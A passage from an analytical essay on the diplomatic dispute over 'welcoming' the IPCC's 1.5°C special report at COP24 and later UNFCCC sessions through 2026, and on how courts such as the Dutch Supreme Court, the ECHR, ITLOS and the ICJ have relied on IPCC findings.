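SBSTA works by consensus, which let the four countries block the word "welcome," but all four were ready to adopt the chair's draft. The countries that wanted a stronger text used the same veto to reject this compromise, which left SBSTA with no conclusions. Many headlines said that the four had blocked the report, but Carbon Brief wrote that furious climate-vulnerable countries had triggered the postponement.

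For the supporters, the compromise was arguably worse than the draft they had objected to, which at least noted the report. In the compromise, SBSTA took no position on the report and gave its title only in a footnote to a sentence thanking its authors. This was close to Russia's proposal to welcome the authors' work and leave out the report.

The European Union also said it wanted language that would apply to "other reports to come in the future." The IPCC was preparing its sixth assessment. If governments had settled once for welcoming the experts' efforts instead of the report, the four objecting countries could have proposed the same wording every time, and the precedents of 2007 and 2014 would have lost much of their force.

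The supporters also lost fairly little by rejecting the draft. Rule 16 kept the question open, and ministers were about to arrive for the second week to negotiate the conference's main decision, so the islands could raise the report again in those talks. The supporters lost the rest of the draft, though, including a paragraph noting the WMO's findings with concern, which they had presumably wanted.

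The dispute also attracted publicity. About 1,500 members of the media had come to Katowice, and a public fight over one word was easier to report than the rulebook. Earth Negotiations Bulletin described a "media tsunami" that may have made up for the weak language on the report in the final decision. REDD-Monitor expressed doubt that accepting the chair's text would have made any difference to the climate, since phasing out fossil fuels was not on the agenda.

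### The islands' case

The islands pointed out that governments had requested the report and had already accepted it. Ronny Jumeau, who had negotiated for the Seychelles in Paris, reminded reporters that "it was our persistence that got the 1.5 report," according to Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science*. Saleemul Huq, the director of a climate research center in Bangladesh, called it "amazing" that countries that had accepted the report in the IPCC would not acknowledge it in the UNFCCC.

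The request for the report doesn't prove much by itself, because someone who commissions a report is free to dislike it. The Panel's acceptance of the report in October is better evidence, and the Maldives had quoted the IPCC's own standard for acceptance. A government that had let the Panel declare that standard met had little reason to refuse to "welcome" the report in December unless the word meant more than politeness.

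Supporters did want the word "welcome" to mean more. The Maldives told the plenary that the report confirmed an "urgent need" to speed up work under the Paris Agreement. Elina Bardram, who headed international relations for the European Commission's climate department, said the conference had to recognize the report and start "genuine global reflection" on whether countries were doing enough. New pledges were due by 2020, and supporters had already said how they would use the word, so a government that wanted to avoid pressure to raise its own pledge had grounds to resist even mild wording.

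This was also a direct attempt to cite IPCC approval against governments that had taken part in it, and it failed in the plenary. The United States responded with the disclaimer it had prepared in October. Saudi Arabia, which had no general disclaimer on record, talked about procedure. Neither argued that the Maldives had misdescribed what acceptance meant.

### The American and Russian cases

The State Department explained its position more clearly to reporters than its delegation had in the plenary. A spokesman told Scientific American that the United States was willing to note the report and thank the scientists, but not to welcome it, "as that would denote endorsement of the report." He added that the United States had said in the IPCC and elsewhere that it did not endorse the findings.

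The US position was at least consistent. Having publicly declined to endorse the report in October, the United States could reasonably avoid any wording in December that others might read as a change of mind. If it had joined in welcoming the report without comment, its October statement would have been harder to rely on the next time another country quoted the summary against it.

It is more doubtful that "welcome" means endorsement. The United States was a party to the UNFCCC in 2007 and 2014, when the COP welcomed the two previous assessments by consensus. If welcoming a report means endorsing it, the United States had endorsed the findings of both, including the 2014 assessment's finding that human influence was extremely likely to be the main cause of recent warming. If it doesn't, the State Department's reason for refusing does not hold. The Trump administration could coherently answer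 that its predecessors had endorsed the science and it did not, but then its objection was to the findings, and the United States had avoided saying which findings it rejected.

American negotiators also treated another report differently at the same conference. In the climate finance talks, governments disagreed over whether to mention the key findings of an assessment by the UNFCCC's Standing Committee on Finance. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, opposed mentioning them. According to the Bulletin, the United States defended the findings as the result of a comprehensive exercise that the committee had adopted by consensus. The island states could have made much the same argument for the 1.5°C report. The finance findings, though, suited the United States, because they showed that finance from developed to developing countries had increased.

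Russia made the simplest argument, that a government can thank people for their work without taking a view on the result. But it never said what it disliked about the report. Alden Meyer of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, had followed the talks for years, and he called Russia's intentions unclear in the Inquirer's *200 countries in climate summit 'welcome' scientific report*. (The article itself shows that its headline is wrong.) Oil is an obvious explanation for all four countries' positions, though none of them gave it as a reason. REDD-Monitor lists them as the world's three largest oil producers and its tenth largest.

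### The Saudi case

Ayman Shasly, a Saudi negotiator in both the UNFCCC and the IPCC, gave the most detailed defense of the refusal. He also worked as a consultant to the Saudi petroleum ministry and had argued with the report's authors at Incheon. Hickman (2018) questioned him in *The Carbon Brief Interview* on December 11, three days after the plenary.

Shasly first objected to the procedure, saying that negotiators had agreed on a clean text in private and the islands had reopened it in front of the press. His objection had some basis. The draft had no brackets, which negotiators use to mark wording still in dispute, and the four countries were defending a text that already existed. But the Bulletin reports that views on the verb "strongly diverged" in the private talks, and the Maldives told the plenary that governments had never reached consensus on paragraph 11. The lack of brackets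 may mean only that the chair had chosen a wording. In any case, a draft isn't agreed until the plenary adopts it, and Saudi Arabia itself had reopened a smaller group's wording at the IPCC plenary in Madrid in 1995.

His second argument was about the report's quality. He said that noting a report meant taking account of it, but welcoming this one would be "giving legitimacy" to work with serious gaps. The authors had too little literature on finance, technology, the cost to developing countries and the harm that climate measures might do to their economies, although governments had included these subjects in the 2016 outline. He wanted to wait for the sixth assessment, then due in 2022, to fill the gaps. A Saudi press statement of December 10 likewise looked forward to a later report that all countries could welcome.

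Some of these gaps were real, and the approved summary acknowledges several of them. Shasly blamed governments more than scientists. In his account, officials in Paris had compared countries' pledges with a 2°C limit because the IPCC had assessed that limit. The island states asked for a comparison with 1.5°C, others replied that there was no literature, and governments ordered a report anyway. He said they had asked the IPCC "to produce something out of nothing" and should in future "stay away from the IPCC." That description fits poorly with a report that has more than 6,000 references. Waiting until 2022 would also have delayed any recognition past the 2020 deadline for new pledges.

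Shasly was least convincing about the figure in the summary that compares the effects of cutting emissions on development goals such as reducing poverty and hunger. He thought it made 1.5°C look too easy by showing the opportunities but not the costs. At Incheon he had asked why the figure treated land and ocean as one category, and the authors removed the ocean. He told Hickman that this made him doubt the figure's scientific value, because it had changed "just from me." But approval sessions exist partly so that delegates can raise such points and authors can respond, and his complaint would have been stronger if the authors had refused.

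Shasly's third argument was about fairness. He said that only about a quarter of the carbon budget was left and that everyone was now competing for it. The report presented 1.5°C as a goal for all countries to achieve together, with no requirement that those that had used up most of the budget make room for the rest. "What is the equity in this? Where is history in this?" he asked. India had raised a similar point at Incheon, and many developing countries share it. But the argument is about who should act, and it depends on the finding that little of the budget remains, so anyone who makes it has a reason to publicize the science. Most of the countries with the smallest historical emissions also supported welcoming the report at Katowice, and Climate Home News reported that the Saudi view of climate justice had alienated other developing countries.

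Hickman asked why Saudi Arabia had endorsed the summary in October. Shasly complained that the revised draft had arrived the night before the session, though he could have answered, as the Americans did, that approval is not endorsement. His complaint was fair, but delegates had then spent six days on the text. ECIU's *COP24*, a commentary from a British climate think tank, called the Saudi position "an absolute U-turn" and the defense of it "preposterous," but allowed that the refusal itself was honest, since the report threatened the kingdom's interests.

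"U-turn" is too strong if it means that Saudi Arabia had declared the findings true in October. But Shasly's claims are harder to reconcile with the IPCC's rules than the American disclaimer, which was compatible with them. Shasly called the report incomplete and its perspective "skewed," which contradicts the judgment the Panel had made in accepting it. Saudi Arabia's recorded objection in October concerned only the references to climate pledges, not gaps in the science.

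### What the conference decided a week later

In the second week the question passed to ministers, and Isabella Lövin of Sweden and Carlos Manuel Rodríguez of Costa Rica led consultations on how to recognize the report. Shasly said he had proposed to the Polish presidency a sentence that would "note" the report and acknowledge its scientific gaps. The talks then moved into small closed meetings. On December 15 the COP adopted decision 1/CP.24, printed in full in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-fourth session* (2019). The table compares paragraphs 24 to 29, which concern the IPCC, with the chair's draft of December 7 and with the 2014 decision, printed in the UNFCCC's *Fifth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2014).

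| | 2014 decision on the previous assessment | Draft of December 7, 2018 | Decision of December 15, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report | "Welcomes" it | "Noted" it | "Welcomes the timely completion" of it |
| Its quality | "Most comprehensive and robust assessment" to date | No judgment; takes note of knowledge gaps | "Reflecting the best available science" |
| Use in UNFCCC talks | "Urges" governments to use it | Nothing | "Invites" governments to use it |
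| Use in national policy | "Encourages" governments to draw on it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Next step | The IPCC should keep providing information | Gaps in observation as a possible theme for a research meeting in June 2019 | SBSTA should consider the report in June 2019 |

Carbon Brief called the wording "somewhat fudged," and the phrase about timely completion certainly is. Taken literally, it means the COP welcomed the fact that the IPCC had finished the report on time. One side can point to the word "welcomes," and the other can point out that it doesn't apply to the report itself.

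The supporters got less than in 2014. The weaker "invites" replaced "urges," and the encouragement to use the report in national policy was dropped. The COP repeated none of the report's findings, such as the 45 percent cut in emissions by 2030. It also asked SBSTA to consider the report in order to improve scientific knowledge about 1.5°C, which Saudi Arabia could read as an admission that the knowledge needed improving.

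But 2014 is a demanding comparison. On December 8 the Maldives had asked to change one word in paragraph 11. If the four objecting countries had agreed, SBSTA would have welcomed the report and taken note of its knowledge gaps in the same paragraph, without commenting on its quality or inviting anyone to use it. A week later the report's supporters got a decision of the full COP, which ranks above the conclusions of a subsidiary body. It included a statement about the quality of the science, an invitation to use the report under every relevant agenda item, and a date for discussing it again. It no longer mentioned the knowledge gaps.

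The phrase "reflecting the best available science" matters most because it is a judgment of the report's quality, and a government can welcome a report without making one. It also echoes the Paris Agreement, under which countries are to reduce emissions "in accordance with best available science." If governments agree that a report reflects such science, others can more easily argue that it shows what the Agreement requires.

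The phrase "best available science" leaves some room for doubt, because the best available science can still be thin. Saudi Arabia could accept the phrase and go on complaining about gaps. It is also less prominent in a clause thanking the IPCC and the scientific community than it would have been in a separate statement. Even so, the four governments had fought over "welcome," the verb journalists were watching, and then conceded more by accepting a description of the report that was closer to an endorsement.

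It is unclear how much the supporters' stand on December 8 contributed to this. The ministers negotiated in private, and the COP might have adopted similar language if SBSTA had only noted the report. But if the supporters had accepted the compromise, the four opposing countries could have argued in the second week that governments had already settled how to respond to the report.

The United States joined the consensus on the decision. The Bulletin's account of the closing plenary mentions a reservation from India about equity in the global stocktake, but none from the United States about the IPCC paragraphs. Ethiopia, speaking for the least developed countries, asked for the record to show that they "wholeheartedly and unequivocally" welcomed the report. The United States had also used a statement on the record in October to express a position missing from the agreed text.

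As far as the published accounts show, China stayed out of the argument over whether to "welcome" the report. At the closing plenary, India spoke for the group of Brazil, South Africa, India and China, and cited the report as evidence that much work remained.

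## How later climate conferences used the report, 2019 to 2026

At Katowice the COP had asked SBSTA to consider the 1.5°C report in Bonn in June 2019. Before that session opened, some governments objected to giving the report its own agenda item. Saudi Arabia said an event, or a discussion under an existing item, would be enough. Paul Watkinson, still SBSTA's chair, got the item onto the agenda through what delegates called a gentlemen's agreement. Third World Network's *Controversy over the IPCC’s 1.5°C Special Report (SR1.5)* and *Summary report, 17–27 June 2019* (2019) from IISD, which publishes Earth Negotiations Bulletin, describe the terms. Governments would discuss the substance of the report, nobody would invoke Rule 16, and the item would close at the end of the session whatever the outcome. If governments couldn't agree on substantive conclusions, they would adopt procedural ones.

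These terms favored anyone who wanted a short text. At Katowice the report's supporters could reject weak wording because Rule 16 kept the question open, but in Bonn a deadlock would end the discussion. The supporters probably accepted the terms because the alternative was a fight over the agenda, which could have delayed the rest of SBSTA's work.

### What each side wanted in the Bonn text

The small islands, the least developed countries and AILAC jointly proposed stressing the report's importance and the urgency of acting on it, and holding workshops where governments could go through the findings with scientists. GPS Daily's *Saudi Arabia accused of nixing emissions mention at UN climate talks* quotes Carlos Fuller, the islands' lead negotiator, as telling reporters, "We want to use its contents." New Zealand wanted the text to mention that countries were already using the findings.

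Saudi Arabia wanted the conclusions to list the report's knowledge gaps, many of which it quoted from the report. Canada replied that the report's confidence levels already accounted for the gaps. The European Union agreed that the gaps existed but called the report a building block and said more IPCC reports were on the way. St. Kitts and Nevis, speaking for the islands, thanked Saudi Arabia for pointing out the gaps and said they were a reason to keep discussing the report.

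Saudi Arabia's position was defensible as long as it quoted the authors. But scientists list research gaps in almost every assessment, mainly to tell other scientists what to study next. A political text that listed those gaps with few or none of the findings would have given a very different impression of the report.

The officials who ran the talks tried to give both sides something. Their second draft, UNFCCC's *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Special Report on Global Warming* (2019), dated June 26, has 16 paragraphs, all in brackets. The next day, SBSTA adopted conclusions with five paragraphs, which the UNFCCC published under the same title (FCCC/SBSTA/2019/L.8).

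| Subject | Draft, June 26 | Conclusions, June 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the report | "Reflects the best available science" | Unchanged |
| Emissions in 2030 | Should be 25–30 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent to hold warming to 1.5°C | Nothing |
| Weaknesses of the report | "Risks and uncertainties" in its methods; gaps that "hamper" its use in decisions | Nothing |
| Further research | Six topics, including the cost of going from 2°C to 1.5°C, equity, and the side effects of climate policies | "Noted the views expressed" on strengthening the science |
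| Workshops | Two, in December 2019 and June 2020 | Nothing |
| Use in national policy | "Welcomed" that some countries were using the report to update their NDCs | Nothing |
| Status of the item | Work completed | Unchanged |

The supporters' biggest loss was the emissions figure. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they noted that emissions in 2030 would have to fall to 40 billion tonnes to stay below 2°C. They also agreed that the special report they were requesting from the IPCC would identify the level for 1.5°C. The June 26 draft gave that level and cited the 2015 paragraph. The level was about half of the 52 to 58 billion tonnes projected in the approved summary under current pledges.

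Saudi Arabia would have gained most from the paragraph on "risks and uncertainties." The report had listed gaps in its own findings, but this paragraph went further and cast doubt on its methods. Because governments would have adopted the paragraph by consensus, anyone could have quoted it against the report for years, including against governments that had defended the report. That explains why some of the report's supporters preferred no substantive text at all. The Ethiopian negotiator Gebru Jember Endalew called it "a mistake" to exclude the report from formal negotiations, but said it was better to "go without anything rather than having a shopping list of issues" (eceee, *UN report on 1.5C blocked from climate talks*, 2019).

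### How the draft fell apart

Delegates had worked through the first six paragraphs when the European Union asked to show a shorter version of the remaining ten on the screen. The island states, the least developed countries, AILAC, Japan, Australia, Norway, Canada and the United States supported the request. Saudi Arabia refused to look at a text it had not helped write and insisted on continuing paragraph by paragraph. India called the proposal a "bolt from the blue." The session then ran out of time.

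The next day Watkinson proposed the short conclusions in a closed meeting. Russia, the United States, Saudi Arabia, the European Union, Norway, India and Iran supported them, some grudgingly, according to Third World Network. The islands at first refused because the text ignored the report's substance, and some governments threatened to break the gentlemen's agreement. IISD's *Highlights and images for 27 June 2019* (2019) calls the outcome a "razor-thin compromise." In the closing plenary, delegates from the Environmental Integrity Group wore T-shirts reading "science is not negotiable," and Tuvalu's Ian Fry said the report should be "welcomed, accepted and not negotiated."

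The governments that had refused to welcome the report at Katowice did not always act as a bloc. The United States, which was one of them, had since partly changed sides. It told the chair it was happy to work on a substantive conclusion, and it supported the European Union's attempt to shorten the passage about the report's shortcomings.

The 2019 Bonn talks closed the one agenda item dedicated to the report, but SBSTA's conclusions recalled the Katowice paragraphs on the IPCC, one of which invites governments to use the report under every relevant agenda item. Climate Diplomacy's *Bonn climate talks* (2019), reprinted from Carbon Brief, therefore overstated the outcome when it reported that the final text had removed any formal inclusion of the findings in future negotiations. The Independent predicted that the outcome would "substantially weaken" the report's influence on policy.

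The supporters also failed to recover the paragraph they had lost at Katowice on the World Meteorological Organization's findings. The agenda item returned in Bonn under Rule 16. Delegates now disagreed over whether to note the findings with "alarm" or "concern," and they settled the dispute by removing the paragraph.

### The numbers enter agreed text

By the time COP25 met in Madrid in December 2019, the IPCC had published two more special reports, one on land and the other on the ocean and the world's ice. In decision 1/CP.25, governments expressed their "appreciation and gratitude" for both and described them as reflecting the best available science. This wording is almost identical to the Bonn formula. The European Union had worried at Katowice that weak wording on one report would be reused for later ones, as it was here. The decision contained neither the 45 percent cut by 2030 nor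 a date for net zero.

In the Glasgow Climate Pact, adopted at COP26 in November 2021, governments returned to the stronger verb and "welcomed" the first part of the IPCC's sixth assessment. They recognized that the impacts of climate change would be much lower at 1.5°C than at 2°C, which was the central finding of the 2018 report. They also recognized that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cutting global CO2 emissions by 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030, and to net zero around mid-century. The percentage, the gas and the base year all match the 2018 summary, and the IPCC had not yet published the mitigation part of the sixth assessment.

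Governments made the wording stronger in one respect when they wrote that the limit "requires" the 45 percent cut. This turned a description of model scenarios into a condition, and the report's authors were not at the negotiation to check the sentence.

At COP27 in 2022, governments replaced the report's figures with a newer one from the sixth assessment, a 43 percent cut in all greenhouse gases from 2019 levels by 2030. This percentage is lower than the report's, but it isn't a weaker target, because it covers more gases and starts from a later year. The first global stocktake, adopted in Dubai in December 2023, added a 60 percent cut by 2035 and net zero CO2 by 2050.

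All four countries that had refused to welcome the report took part in these decisions, and none of them blocked the numbers. For the United States, the obvious reason is that the Biden administration had replaced the Trump administration. No such change explains Saudi Arabia, Russia or Kuwait. They may have found the figures easier to accept in a large package that also included provisions they wanted. The sentence also describes what a temperature limit requires of the world as a whole, without obliging any single country to act. As with IPCC approval, an outsider can infer little about what a government believes from its joining the consensus.

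The stocktake also settled India's argument with the authors at Incheon over the total carbon budget, because the sixth assessment did include a figure for it. In Dubai, governments acknowledged that past emissions account for about four fifths of the total budget for a 50% chance of staying within 1.5°C.

They also noted in Dubai that the IPCC had earlier indicated developed countries must cut their emissions by 25 to 40 percent below 1990 levels by 2020, "which was not achieved." The range comes from scenarios in the 2007 mitigation report, but here too it had turned into a "must," and developing countries were still using it against developed ones 16 years later. Governments that approve a finding can also have reason to fear it, because it can be quoted against them long after the officials who approved it have retired.

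### Belém and Antalya

By the time COP30 met in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, limiting warming to 1.5°C without overshoot no longer looked realistic. Governments resolved to limit how far and for how long warming exceeds that level, but they did not agree on a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels.

A year later, at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, the presidency sought agreement on an overall political text, the "Antalya pact." The first draft, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), dated November 16, included a resolve to return warming to below 1.5°C "as early as possible within this century." The paragraphs on the temperature goal in the last UNFCCC draft, dated November 22, omit that resolve. They express deep concern that warming will exceed 1.5°C "in the next few years" and call for deep, rapid and sustained cuts "in line with 1.5 °C pathways," but give no percentage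 or date for the cuts.

The drafts also show how a finding can be misstated when no scientist checks the wording. According to the November 16 version, past emissions "of developed country Parties" had used up about four fifths of the carbon budget, but the IPCC's finding concerns the emissions of all countries. By November 19, the UNFCCC draft had dropped the reference to developed countries.

The pact failed in the final hours. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the European Union, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it because it had no clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), written for Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung put most of the blame on the European Union and report that many developing countries would have adopted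 the text despite its flaws. The two accounts differ on who was being unreasonable, but in both, governments that wanted more refused the last text on offer, as the report's supporters had done at Katowice. Unlike at Katowice, no second week of talks followed. The failed pact had also included a planned high-level dialogue on the science of overshoot.

SBSTA, the UNFCCC committee, had less difficulty in 2026 with the agenda item that had caused the trouble in 2018. In its November 13 draft on research, it "noted" the weather agency's latest publications and expressed concern about the state of the climate, wording that governments had been unable to agree on in Bonn. The draft also states that bringing temperatures back to 1.5°C by 2100 would require net zero CO2 emissions, followed by a period in which the world removes more CO2 than it emits.

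### Influence on national targets

The report could affect national policy without help from the COP. In Bonn, several governments said it had already influenced their policies, and IISD concluded that countries were using it even though there had been no substantive discussion of it. These were the governments' own accounts, and a government can easily credit a famous report for a policy. There is firmer evidence in a few cases.

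Britain is the clearest example of a government using the report to revise its climate target. A week after the Incheon session, the government asked its statutory adviser, the Committee on Climate Change, to reconsider the country's long-term target of an 80 percent cut in emissions by 2050 in light of the report. The committee recommended net zero by 2050 in May 2019, and the new target became law on June 27, the same day SBSTA declared its work on the report complete.

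New Zealand's climate law of November 2019 requires a cut of 24 to 47 percent in methane from farming and waste by 2050. That range almost certainly comes from the report's 1.5°C pathways. It describes the whole world, and New Zealand's farmers and environmentalists have argued since then about whether it suits a country with so many cows.

Net-zero targets had other causes too, and many governments would probably have adopted some kind of target without the report. In the Paris Agreement, governments had already set the aim of balancing emissions and removals in the second half of the century. In 2017, Sweden passed a law requiring net zero by 2045. European Union leaders asked for a long-term climate strategy in March 2018. The school strikes followed in 2019, while wind and solar power kept getting cheaper.

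The report's most likely contribution is the date for net zero. "The second half of the century" could mean 2090, whereas the summary gave a year, around 2050, for limiting warming to 1.5°C. Governments could still adopt the goal of net zero and ignore that date. Saudi Arabia and Russia both announced targets for 2060 shortly before the Glasgow conference, and Kuwait did so a year later. Their target is a decade after the whole world reaches net zero in the report's pathways. These promises are still surprising from three oil exporters that had refused to welcome the report, and they suggest that the refusal did not commit them to much either.

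### What the refusal cost

On one view, the refusal had very little effect. The COP called the report the best available science a week later, countries included its numbers in agreed text in 2021, and those that wanted to use the report did so. The researcher Kate Dooley said during the Bonn session that no outcome there would affect the Paris Agreement, and she was right about the agreement's goal.

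The three-year delay came at a bad time, however, because new and updated pledges were due by 2020, and governments wrote them without an agreed figure for what 1.5°C required in 2030. The pandemic caused one year of the delay by postponing the Glasgow conference. The other two years are harder to excuse, since governments had said in 2015 that they wanted the figure.

The dispute over "welcome" is not to blame for the missing emissions figure, because the change that the islands asked for on December 8, 2018, would have put no number in the text. At Katowice, the Polish presidency tried separately to include a 2030 emissions target in line with 1.5°C, but the COP left it out, according to *Time to Translate Research Findings on Global Warming of 1.5 °C*, a commentary from IGES, a Japanese research institute. In Bonn, the figure was lost with the rest of the draft. All four countries could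 have agreed to welcome the report and still kept the figure out. According to the same commentary, at least 32 governments promised at Katowice to raise their ambition by 2020, and they were free to use the figure anyway.

A more serious charge is that the episode taught objectors they could dispute science in the negotiations without consequences. Saudi Arabia had contested IPCC wording since at least 1995, so it did not need to learn this. It also failed to get the language on uncertainty it wanted into the Bonn conclusions. But it did learn that the report's supporters would give up the findings to keep that language out, which is useful knowledge for a government that mainly wants a short text.

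Since then, the resistance has moved from the findings to how other bodies use them. In Antalya, governments tried to extend a UNFCCC work program on cutting emissions. The proposed text said that countries should exchange views in the program "taking into account, as appropriate," the outcome of the global stocktake, which now contains the IPCC's numbers. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *Failure to agree on continuation of Mitigation Work Programme* that Russia and the Arab Group refused to accept this text, arguing that it would turn the program into a tool for enforcing the stocktake. They could make this objection without questioning any scientific finding. A group of developing countries offered to delete the paragraph, but Russia rejected that too, and the matter went to the next session under Rule 16.

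Governments are also disputing the schedule of the next IPCC reports. Dozens of European, African and Pacific countries want the reports before the second stocktake in 2028, while others accuse countries including Saudi Arabia, Russia and India of trying to delay them until 2029, according to Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia defends stance on climate reports amid COP31 fight* (2026). The Saudi delegation replied that it was "not seeking to delay climate science" and wanted enough time for review and for developing countries to take part. That concern is reasonable, and the late drafts at Incheon lend it some support. But the statement didn't say when Saudi Arabia wants the reports to appear. If they come out after the stocktake, governments will have to assess their progress with findings from 2023 or earlier, and newer findings will have been kept out without anyone having to object to the text.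 Several countries wanted the Antalya pact to mention the dispute, but the pact collapsed.

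## How courts have treated findings that governments approved

At a climate conference, a government that dislikes a finding can block text that uses it, but it has no such veto in court. Judges choose the evidence they rely on, and they may quote a report against a government that refused to welcome it.

In October 2018 the United States denied that approving the summary or accepting the report implied endorsement. Whether a disclaimer like this would protect a government in court depends on what the judges use the report for.

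### A duty and the evidence of what it requires

A scientific finding could create a legal duty, so that a government would have to cut emissions because it had approved a sentence about how far they must fall. Or it could serve as evidence of what an existing duty requires.

Suppose the law requires a landlord to keep a building safe, and an engineer reports that a balcony can hold four people. The report itself doesn't oblige the landlord to do anything, but if he lets ten people onto the balcony, he has probably broken the law. Arguing that he received the report without endorsing it won't help him much. He would have to show that the engineer was wrong, or that the law doesn't cover balconies.

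A government with a non-endorsement statement is in a similar position. The statement helps it rebut a claim that it promised something, but helps much less against a claim that it knew of a danger, because its delegation will have read the summary while spending six days on it.

Four courts have relied heavily on the IPCC in ruling on what governments must do about climate change. All four used its findings as evidence of what an existing duty required.

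### Urgenda and the 25 percent target

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the Netherlands for cutting emissions too slowly. In 2015 a district court ordered the state to bring emissions at least 25 percent below 1990 levels by the end of 2020, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld the order on December 20, 2019. The Supreme Court based its ruling on Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protect life and private and family life. These articles require a government to take suitable measures against a real and immediate risk it knows about. The court held that the state had to do "its part" against climate change, however small its share of global emissions.

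The convention contains no percentages, so the judges had to decide how much was enough. They took the figure from the 25 to 40 percent range for developed countries in the 2007 IPCC report on mitigation. The state objected that this range was not legally binding and that the state had never agreed to it. The judges accepted that the range was not binding, but gave it weight because governments had repeated it at successive climate conferences, from Cancún in 2010 to Paris in 2015. They treated this record as "common ground," a term in European human rights law for what states widely accept. Courts may interpret the convention in light of common ground even where the texts that record it are not binding.

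Government approval of IPCC findings played almost no part in this reasoning. The range comes from a box in chapter 13 of the underlying report, which governments had accepted but not approved. The judges mentioned that the Netherlands is a member of the IPCC, an intergovernmental organization, but drew no conclusion from Dutch consent to the report. Governments do not approve the UN Environment Programme's annual reports on the gap between countries' pledges and the cuts needed, but the judges relied on those too.

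The judges also relied on the conference decisions when they rejected the state's argument that the IPCC's assessment of 2013 and 2014 had superseded the 25 to 40 percent range. They replied that the assessment gave no targets for 2020, and that the conferences of 2014 and 2015 had still referred to the old range. Most scenarios in the assessment also assumed that countries would remove CO2 from the air on a scale that no existing technology allowed.

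The state's record may have hurt its case most. Until 2011 it had aimed for a 30 percent cut, and in 2009 a minister had told parliament that the 25 to 40 percent range was "necessary to stay on a credible track" to 2°C. It then adopted the European Union's 20 percent target without giving a scientific reason. By the time of the appeal it was planning a 49 percent cut by 2030, and a straight line to its long-term target implied a 28 percent cut in 2020. The judges held that the state had to explain why a smaller cut was still responsible, and that it had failed to do so.

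The minister's letter was an endorsement in the strict sense because the government had stated the finding as its own position. Urgenda would have had a weaker case if the Netherlands had only approved IPCC summaries and disclaimed them each time, though it would still have had the conference decisions to rely on.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands ruled cautiously. It held that courts could derive a legal obligation from non-binding texts only in clear-cut cases, set the target at the bottom of the range, and left the choice of measures to the state. According to International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands*, the country met the target in 2020 but missed the same level in later years, partly because emissions rose again after the Covid-19 lockdowns.

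### The Swiss case in Strasbourg

On April 9, 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an association of older Swiss women who had accused their government of doing too little about climate change. The Council of Europe's *Three climate change rulings from the European Court of Human Rights* reports that the judges found violations of Article 8 and of the right of access to a court. The judgment is final, and a committee of the member governments supervises how Switzerland carries it out.

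According to Baehr (2024), a summary that the applicants published, the IPCC's reports were the main scientific basis for the judgment. The judges took as established the central finding of the 2018 report, that the risks would be lower if warming stayed within 1.5°C. One of their criticisms was that Switzerland had never worked out, through a carbon budget or otherwise, how much it could still emit.

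In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights gave particular importance to IPCC reports because of their rigorous method, which includes how the Panel reviews and approves them. The court thus treated approval as a sign of quality, much as a scientist would treat peer review. This reasoning would apply equally to a government that had missed the approval session or disclaimed the result.

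The judges also required governments to keep their emissions targets up to date "with due diligence, and based on the best available evidence." A new IPCC report can therefore change what the convention requires of a government, whether or not a climate conference has welcomed the report. According to Strasbourg Observers (2024), a blog on the court's case law, Judge Eicke dissented in part and thought courts were poorly equipped to judge compliance with this requirement. His concern was reasonable because the 2018 summary gave only global figures for cutting emissions, whereas the Dutch judges could use a range that the IPCC had given for developed countries as a group. Calculating a Swiss share from global figures requires a decision about what is fair, and governments have never agreed on that.

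### The law of the sea tribunal

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), in Hamburg, considered the issue at the request of a commission of small island states. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges governments to take "necessary measures" against ocean pollution, and the tribunal held that greenhouse gases count as pollution. Nadarajah (2025) notes that governments cannot simply decide for themselves which measures are necessary. The tribunal said this should be "determined objectively," taking into account the best available science, among other factors. According to a summary from Queen Mary University of London, the tribunal took that science from the IPCC's work, which it said reflects "the scientific consensus."

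The ITLOS (2024) opinion of May 21 describes approval in more detail than the other international opinion. It explains the difference between approval, acceptance and adoption, and quotes the strong description of endorsement in the IPCC's fact sheet. Tomas Heidar, one of the tribunal's judges, later singled out this explanation of how member countries review and endorse the reports. The United States had read the same rules much more narrowly at Incheon.

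Although the tribunal explained the difference, it gave approved and accepted text the same weight. It cited the 2018 report for the finding that climate risks are higher at 1.5°C than today but lower than at 2°C, which is in the approved summary. It also cited the report for the finding that limiting warming to 1.5°C implies net zero CO2 emissions around 2050, taking the wording from a chapter that governments had only accepted. The judges noted that most participants had recognized the IPCC's reports as authoritative and that none had challenged them.

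### The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, faced the broadest question. In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked it what international law obliges states to do about greenhouse gas emissions. The resolution had 132 sponsoring countries and passed without a vote. Before the hearings, the judges invited IPCC authors to The Hague to explain their main findings, according to the ICJ's *The Court meets with scientists of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2024). Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, who had proposed the compromise on climate pledges at Incheon, led the group.

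In the opinion of July 23, 2025, the judges mention that governments review each summary line by line, but the reason they give for relying on the reports is that the participants in the case "agree" they are the best available science. Most of the findings they cite come from the 2023 synthesis report. They also quote the conclusion that warming of 1.5°C "is not considered 'safe' for most nations," from chapter 5 of the 2018 report. Governments never negotiated the chapters, as the United States correctly said in 2018, but this made no difference to how the judges used them.

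The judges applied the science to several existing duties, including the duty under customary law (the unwritten rules that states accept as binding) to prevent significant environmental harm. Foster, a legal scholar, points out that the standard of best available science also applies when judges determine the risk of such harm, and that the opinion cites the 2023 Summary for Policymakers on this point.

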